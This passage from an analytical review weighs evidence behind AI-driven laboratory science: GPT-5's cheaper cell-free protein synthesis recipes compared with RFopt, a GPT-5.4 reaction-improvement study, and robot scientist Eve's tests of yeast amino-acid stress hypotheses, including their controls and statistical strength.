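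The final comparison with RFopt has a similar problem. The table gives RFopt's published figures alongside three of GPT-5's recipes.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFopt | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | About 0.25 |
| 1777863_77 | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| 1793122_35 | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| 1793119_36 | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |

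GPT-5 searched for recipes using robots and 384-well plates, but the $422 cost came from reactions that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, the format used for RFopt. Reactions in tubes generally produce more protein, probably because more oxygen reaches them. A recipe that does well in plates may not be the cheapest in tubes. The cheapest recipe in tubes made only slightly more protein in plates than the published estimate for RFopt. The second recipe made nearly three times as much as RFopt in plates, which would be useful in an automated laboratory, but its replicates varied widely.

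The published figures also allow an estimate of where the saving came from. A litre of RFopt costs $1,676, of which $143 is for reagents and $1,533 for lysate and DNA. GPT-5's cheapest recipe yields 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre costs about $1,283. If its reagents cost $26 per gram, the figure Smith and colleagues give for their reagent saving, then about $79 of this is for reagents and $1,204 for lysate and DNA. The next table shows the effect of making the changes one at a time.

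| Change | Cost per gram |
|---|---|
| RFopt as published | $698 |
| Less lysate and DNA, with the same yield | $561 |
| Cheaper reagents | $535 |
| Higher yield | $422 |

About half of the reduction therefore comes from using less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol, not GPT-5, set the lysate at 25 per cent of the volume and the DNA at 5 nanomoles per litre, compared with 30 per cent and 8.7 for RFopt. Changing the order of the rows would alter each share somewhat. The calculation also assumes that RFopt would keep its yield with less lysate, but Olsen and colleagues found that its yield was fairly sensitive to the amount. GPT-5's reagents may have helped keep the yield high despite the smaller amounts, so some of that part of the saving may be due to them.

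Better lysate or DNA could also explain some of the higher yield. Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices for lysate and DNA as the RFopt paper to make the costs comparable. If Ginkgo's lysate was more productive, the extra protein appears as a saving in the calculation even if that lysate cost more to make.

Yields can differ widely between laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues tested nine published formulations, one with a reported yield of 4.0 grams per litre gave 1.01, and one reported at 0.7 gave 1.11. Some of the formulations had been designed for other bacterial strains. RFopt's yields varied less, staying within about 9 per cent of one another at three sites. GPT-5's 27 per cent advantage is larger than that variation, so it may be real, but none of the three sites used Ginkgo's lysate. Testing RFopt alongside GPT-5's recipe, both made with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA, would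 separate the effect of the reagent mix from that of the lysate and DNA.

GPT-5 also had RFopt as a starting point from Step 3 onwards. Its cheapest recipe uses the same ingredients as RFopt in different proportions, except that guanine replaces GMP, one of the RNA building blocks. Olsen and colleagues had already reported that guanine and ribose could replace GMP. The largest change in the reagents was a cut in the total concentration of building blocks, including guanine, from 9.45 to 1.6 millimoles per litre. GPT-5 made a useful saving by refining a human recipe rather than independently discovering a new one.

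Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, notes that the $422 covers only the reaction's ingredients, not the full cost of manufacturing. He also says that the human researchers had reached far lower costs of $55 and $36 per gram, but those figures cover only reagents and exclude lysate and DNA.

### Twelve other proteins

Because sfGFP is stable and easy to make, a good recipe for it may not suit other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried recipe 1793119_36 on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and nine were detectable with a more sensitive test. The researchers conclude that some proteins may need further optimisation.

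The test does not show whether GPT-5's recipe is less versatile than RFopt, because the researchers did not compare the two on these twelve proteins. Olsen and colleagues detected all 15 therapeutic proteins they tried with RFopt, but they chose different proteins and adjusted the mixture to help those proteins fold.

Ginkgo Bioworks now sells an AI-optimised mix, the *CFPS Economy kit*, which it advertises as producing over 40 per cent more protein per dollar than its standard kit. This is similar to the published saving but uses a different baseline, so it does not confirm the comparison with RFopt.

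### More experiments or better choices

GPT-5 and the robots tested about 24 times as many compositions as Olsen and colleagues, who needed roughly 175 hours of laboratory work. Even Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to scale. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports him saying that the model did better because it ran experiments around the clock and shared data across many hypotheses, not because it was smarter than scientists.

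An ordinary optimisation program might have done as well with the same robots. *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system for the same kind of problem that uses an active-learning algorithm to choose informative and varied mixtures to test. Smith and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with such an algorithm.

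*Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) tested a language model combined with a statistical optimiser on recipes for plant-based yoghurt. It recommends letting the model choose experiments directly if the budget is very small, if a strong model has nearly noise-free measurements, or if the model's first proposal is already close to the best. The Ginkgo experiment had a large budget and noisy measurements, so by this rule an optimiser would probably have helped. The rule is tentative because each yoghurt trial ran only once.

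A language model can suggest new ingredients, while an optimiser with a fixed list cannot. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 reagents, and several appear in the best recipes. Olsen and colleagues found that adding and removing ingredients was essential to their success, and that computer predictions with a fixed list were not enough. The new reagents may therefore have mattered more than GPT-5's choice of amounts, although it used them sparingly in Step 2.

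Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal", but he later questioned whether the comparison was fair. 张 reports in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制* that Jewett contrasted OpenAI's roughly 30,000 robotic experiments with the 1,231 his students did by hand, and asked who would find the better recipe if both sides had robots.

His question led to a contest, which The Information covered in *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*. Ginkgo first planned to match Jewett against OpenAI's agents, then opened the contest to any scientist. Under the revised plan, Ginkgo's robots would test every team's recipes for three proteins between mid-October and the end of 2026, starting with sfGFP. Later rounds would also check whether the proteins had folded correctly. Using the same laboratory for everyone should remove much of the uncertainty about lysate and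 equipment, though teams could still differ in computing power or outside help.

### A later study with a direct comparison

In June 2026, OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* described a study that makes attribution easier. GPT-5.4 worked with an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one to improve a version of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and often gives low yields with a group of compounds found in many medicines.

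GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds and compared ten oxidants. Under the improved conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated the comparison by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, and the yield was higher for 11 of them. If TEMPO made no difference, the yield would be higher for at least 11 of the 14 pairs by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

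Testing the additive against a comparison reaction in the same laboratory gives good evidence that it helps, but people and AI share the credit for finding it. Scientists wrote the prompts, and a system built around GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists chose four of the highest-ranked proposals to test and ruled out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. The experiments supported three of the four proposals and refuted the other.

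Repeating the reactions by hand also tested whether the gain depended on the robots' tiny reaction volumes. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, writes that automated laboratories can run experiments faster than people, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. For the TEMPO reaction, OpenAI says that independent laboratories have yet to reproduce the improvement and that chemists still need to work out how the additive produces it.

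## Yeast hypotheses refuted and revised in the laboratory

GPT-5 could find a cheaper recipe without knowing why an ingredient helped, but robotic laboratories can also test claims about how living cells work. Ross King's group has done this with yeast for about twenty years. Its first *robot scientist*, Adam, looked for the genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. Biologists knew the enzymes existed but not which genes encoded them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 of these enzymes, tested them by growing strains that each lacked one gene, and confirmed 12. People verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. Adam also wrongly concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, after tests with 11 nutrients had supported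 the idea. The gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same results, but Adam's model of yeast left out that kind of regulation. The group's second robot scientist, Eve, searched for drugs. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 review, Eve used machine learning to choose which compounds to test instead of trying them all, and in 2015 its developers reported that an anticancer compound, which *Nobel Turing Challenge* identifies as TP-470, might work against malaria.

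Eve is now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) used it to test hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast under stress.

### From 60,000 facts to 1,933 hypotheses

The researchers derived these hypotheses from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, not from a language model. The facts include which strains lose their resistance to a chemical when a particular gene is missing. *Inductive logic programming*, a method that searches facts for rules covering many examples, found 735 rules in the database. One rule covers the strains with reduced resistance to lithium when grown in 0.1 M lithium chloride.

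The next step linked the rules to the chemistry inside the cell. An earlier study had measured the amino acids in thousands of yeast strains, each lacking one gene, and 390 of the rules picked out different sets of these strains. For each amino acid, Brunnsåker and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the form

level = b₀ + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₃₉₀r₃₉₀

where r₁ is 1 if the first rule covers a strain and 0 if it does not, and so on. The fitting method sets the weakest coefficients to exactly zero. Each coefficient that remained became a hypothesis. There were 1,933 of them across 16 amino acids, or about 31 per cent of the 6,240 possible pairs. The lithium rule had a negative coefficient for arginine, which means that strains sensitive to lithium tended to contain less arginine.

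This association does not show that low arginine causes the sensitivity, because a missing gene might lower a cell's arginine and weaken its resistance to lithium by separate routes. One test is to give cells extra arginine and see whether they resist lithium better.

### From a hypothesis to a plate of yeast

Agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, designed the experiments. The first agent received a hypothesis and the laboratory's protocols and constraints. It explained the hypothesis and wrote several versions of a plan. A second agent picked the best version based on relevance to yeast, safety and how well it met the constraints. A third agent rewrote the plan as a structured file. If the file failed a check against the original hypothesis and constraints, the agent could rewrite it up to three times. Ordinary software then arranged the samples on a plate, calculated the volumes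 and wrote instructions for the robots.

Gower (2026), in *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery*, explains that the team designed the system around the laboratory equipment, its least flexible part. They first worked out which experiments the equipment could do, then limited the hypotheses to a form that those experiments could test. Gower also argues that a fact invented by a language model does little harm if it only leads to a hypothesis, because the experiment will test the hypothesis. An invented concentration in the plan would be worse, since it would change the experiment. In earlier trials with hypotheses that combined several conditions, the models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

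People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, moved files between computers that were not networked, and reviewed every plan for safety. The university's announcement, Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, suggests more autonomy than the article does, which says the workflow is not fully automated.

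### Two links and a negative control

Each hypothesis has two parts. The first is that adding an amino acid to the growth medium raises its level inside the cell. The second is that this higher level changes the cell's resistance to a source of stress, such as caffeine or an acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues divided the hypotheses this way themselves. They suggest that a language model might do this in future, but they have not tried it.

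A typical experiment compared four kinds of culture: one with no supplement, one with a low dose of the amino acid, one with a high dose, and one with a different amino acid as a negative control. The robots grew each kind with and without the stressor, making eight groups. For the control, the software chose an amino acid with a coefficient of zero for the rule in question, so the regression gave no reason to expect an effect. Eve tracked growth for 20 hours by measuring how cloudy the cultures became. A mass spectrometer then measured the chemicals inside the cells.

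To test the second link, the researchers looked for an *interaction*, a difference between the growth of cultures given both the supplement and the stressor and the growth expected from their separate effects. The table shows what each possible outcome implies.

| Level inside the cell | Resistance | Control | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Changes as predicted | Much smaller effect | Support for both links |
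| Rises | Does not change, or changes the opposite way | Any | Evidence against the second link |
| Does not rise | Changes as predicted | Much smaller effect | The supplement matters, but probably by another route |
| Does not rise | Does not change, or changes the opposite way | Any | The supplement does not work as predicted, but the second link is still untested |
| Any | Changes | Similar or larger effect | The effect is not specific to this amino acid |

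If the laboratory had measured only growth, it could not have distinguished the second row from the fourth. Measuring the level inside the cell lets the experiment test an auxiliary assumption, which makes the Duhem problem easier to handle.

The test of the first link has two gaps. The researchers compared the levels only in cultures without the stressor, so they had to assume that stressed cells take up the supplement in the same way. They also measured the levels only at the end. If cells absorbed glutamate in the first hour and used it up by the twentieth, the measurement would have missed the rise.

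### The nine results

Brunnsåker and colleagues took seven hypotheses about five amino acids from the original pool and tested them. The eighth was a revision of one of these, and they judged the ninth from stored data. In some cases the association involved too little of an amino acid, so they added more of it and predicted the opposite effect. The predictions below are for adding the amino acid.

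| | Association | Level inside the cell | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less arginine, more resistance to caffeine | Rose | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| 2 | More glutamate, less resistance to spermine | Unclear | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| 3 | More glutamate, less resistance to formic acid | Unclear | Lower | Higher | No |
| 4 | Less glutamine, less resistance to acetic acid | Disputed | Higher | Lower | No |
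| 5 | More lysine, less resistance to concentrated sucrose | Rose | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| 6 | Less arginine, less resistance to lithium | Rose | Higher | Unclear | No |
| 7 | More proline, more resistance to lactic acid | Rose | Higher | Unclear | No |
| 8 | More aminoadipate, more resistance to formic acid | Fell | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| 9 | More proline, less resistance to formic acid | Unclear | Lower | Unclear | No |

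Resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases, changed in the opposite direction in three, and did not clearly change in the other three. Only the first hypothesis passed on both links and on specificity.

The article contradicts itself on two of the rows. For hypothesis 3, its summary table lists a predicted rise in resistance and an observed fall, while the text reports a rise, contrary to the prediction. The text is probably right, because the rule in Brunnsåker (2025), *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, links more glutamate to decreased resistance. The prediction failed either way. The conflict over hypothesis 4 matters more. Glutamine rose inside the cells according to the table, but not significantly according to the text. The result counts against the second link only if glutamine did rise; otherwise that link is still untested.

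### Arginine, glutamate and lysine

Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast, as predicted. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4 per cent, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5 per cent for each millimole per litre (mM). Combining them produced an interaction that cut growth by a further 19.0 per cent per mM of arginine. The analysis uses the logarithm of growth, so these effects multiply. With caffeine and 5 mM of arginine, the separate effects would leave about 41 per cent of normal growth, and the interaction reduces that to about 14 per cent. Arginine also built up inside the cells. The researchers suggest that both substances act on TORC1, a group of proteins that helps control growth, but the experiment did not test this.

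Again as predicted, adding glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, by 4.6 per cent per mM. But the level of glutamate inside the cells did not rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues think the cells may turn glutamate into another compound that causes the sensitivity. The results support the predicted effect, but not the original explanation for it.

The lysine result was the clearest refutation. The rule predicted that lysine would make yeast less resistant to a 30 per cent sucrose solution, which draws water out of cells. Lysine did build up inside the cells, as predicted, but it protected them. Growth under stress was 8.9 per cent higher per mM than the separate effects of lysine and sucrose would predict, which compounds to about 135 per cent at 10 mM. For valine, the control, the increase at the same dose was only 22.5 per cent.

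The association behind the lysine prediction may still be real. If yeast makes lysine to protect itself, the strains that cope worst with sucrose might need it most and so contain the most. The regression would then link high lysine to low resistance even though lysine helps. Adding lysine showed whether it helps or harms, which data on existing strains could not have done.

### Controls that were not inert

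The control amino acid had a statistically significant effect in all of the first seven experiments, and in at least six it changed how the yeast responded to the stressor. For example, arginine made caffeine about 65 per cent more harmful at 5 mM, but alanine, the control, also made it 31.6 per cent more harmful. The researchers still counted the arginine effect as specific because it was larger. "Specific" therefore means that the chosen amino acid had a larger effect than one other amino acid, or the opposite effect.

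The controls changed the conclusion in two cases. Glutamine at 10 mM made acetic acid about 36 per cent more harmful, but the leucine control made it 36.9 per cent more harmful, so the effect was not specific to glutamine. In the formic acid experiment, glutamate at 10 mM improved growth by about 148 per cent relative to the separate effects, but the control improved it by 486 per cent and almost cancelled the acid's effect. The article identifies this control as alanine, though a figure in Brunnsåker's thesis labels it both arginine and alanine.

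Without these controls, each result would have looked like an effect specific to one amino acid. The yeast grew in a medium without amino acids, so adding almost any amino acid may change how it copes with stress. Comparing the tested amino acid with five or six others, rather than just one, would show whether its effect is unusual.

Alanine also changed the levels of other amino acids. In the lithium experiment, it lowered the arginine inside the cells and made them less resistant to lithium, as the original association would suggest. Adding arginine raised its level but did not make the cells more resistant. Both results would make sense if a shortage of arginine harms the cells but a surplus brings no benefit. The hypothesis would then be true even though the reversed test failed. Alanine could also have weakened the cells in some other way, so a better test would lower arginine directly.

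### From a failed prediction to aminoadipate

The formic acid experiment did not support its hypothesis, but it produced a chemical profile of every culture. Brunnsåker and colleagues fitted a regression to the profiles of the acid-treated cultures to find which chemicals were associated with better growth. They chose the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, which yeast produces as it makes lysine. Their new hypothesis was that more aminoadipate makes yeast more resistant to formic acid.

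Here the system revised a claim and put the new one through the same steps as the others. The summary table traces the new claim to hypothesis 4, but the text traces it to hypothesis 3. The text must be right, because only hypothesis 3 involved formic acid. The new experiment used fresh cultures, which matters because the old data had suggested the new claim and so could not also test it.

Growth in cultures with both formic acid and aminoadipate was 7 per cent higher per mM than expected from the two compounds' separate effects (p < 0.05). The researchers call this a partial rescue and say that it confirms the hypothesis, but there are reasons for caution.

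Both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, and the researchers warn that saturation may have affected the result. For example, if two poisons each cut growth by 90 per cent and act independently, together they should leave 1 per cent of normal growth. An instrument that reads 3 per cent even when hardly anything is growing would give three times the expected value, which would be mistaken for a rescue. Even a real interaction of this kind means only that the combination did less damage than expected, not that cells in formic acid grew better once they received aminoadipate.

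The other reason is that, according to the summary table, aminoadipate levels inside the cells fell when the researchers added more. This is the opposite of what the first link in the hypothesis predicts, and the text does not discuss it. The sign could be a misprint, like those for hypothesis 3. If it is correct, aminoadipate may protect yeast, but not by building up inside the cell as the hypothesis says.

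The regression may also have picked up an effect of the control. In the formic acid experiment, cultures given the control amino acid grew best by far. If the regression included them, it would have linked better growth to any chemical whose level this amino acid raises, whether or not that chemical protects yeast.

Wik's announcement describes a closed-loop laboratory, and in it one of the researchers says that the system iteratively refines its understanding. An earlier preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, called the refinement only a proof of concept. The results did decide one later experiment. But Brunnsåker writes in his thesis that the system does not explicitly update its own models, so the failed predictions did not change the coefficients behind the other hypotheses. After the lysine result, for instance,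 the system could still propose similar hypotheses about lysine with the same confidence as before.

### A hypothesis judged from stored data

The original pool also contained a hypothesis that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. Before planning an experiment, the system searched its database and found relevant results from the aminoadipate experiment. Proline had been the negative control there, so the laboratory had already grown yeast with proline and formic acid together.

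The search worked because the database describes hypotheses, experiments and measurements in compatible ways. It records a hypothesis as one state of the organism that implies another, such as "less arginine" implying "more resistance to caffeine", and uses standard terms for each chemical and trait. A query can therefore find every culture that received proline and formic acid, even if the experiment was about something else, such as aminoadipate. A written report on that experiment might have mentioned proline only in passing.

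The stored data showed no loss of resistance, so Brunnsåker and colleagues gave the hypothesis a lower priority, which spared them an experiment. Lowering its priority was right because the data do not refute it. Proline levels inside the cells had not clearly risen, so the second link remains untested. Gower says more cautiously that the data "partially assess" the hypothesis.

Keeping failed results in this form also helps control errors from repeated testing. If the system has to consult earlier results first, a later pass counts as one success among several attempts.

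### How strong the evidence is

The article's numbers are consistent with eight experiments, each with eight groups of ten cultures, or 640 cultures in all. Ten cultures per group are enough to detect an effect as large as lysine's, but each hypothesis was tested on only one plate. Software arranged the samples to limit the effect of their position on the plate, but a wrongly mixed stock solution would have produced the same false result in all ten cultures. Repeating the experiment on another day with new solutions would guard against this better than adding cultures to the same plate.

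The researchers also made many comparisons and describe no correction for them. If we count only the main interaction in each of the eight experiments, a simple correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The results for arginine with caffeine, lysine with sucrose and glutamate with formic acid would remain significant, since each has p < 0.001. The spermine result is borderline (p < 0.01). The aminoadipate result would probably not remain significant, because the article reports it only as p < 0.05. Colquhoun calculated that a p-value close to 0.05 is weak evidence for a real effect.

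The experiments also give little reason to trust the direction of the system's predictions. Tests of five of the seven original hypotheses showed a clear change in resistance, but only two of those changes were in the predicted direction. A system that predicted the direction correctly 80 per cent of the time would score that low only about 6 per cent of the time, while random guessing would do so half the time. The seven were among the hypotheses with the largest coefficients, so the rest of the 1,933 are unlikely to do better. The system may still be useful for finding pairs of substances that affect each other, as long as researchers determine the direction of the effect by experiment.

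Brunnsåker and colleagues report no repeat of these experiments by hand or in another laboratory, whereas people did check some of Adam's conclusions. They published their data and code, so other researchers can redo the analysis, but finding out whether the effects recur would require growing new cultures. Repeating the experiment is most important for the aminoadipate result. A repeat with lower doses of both substances would show whether the rescue still appears when neither comes close to stopping growth by itself.
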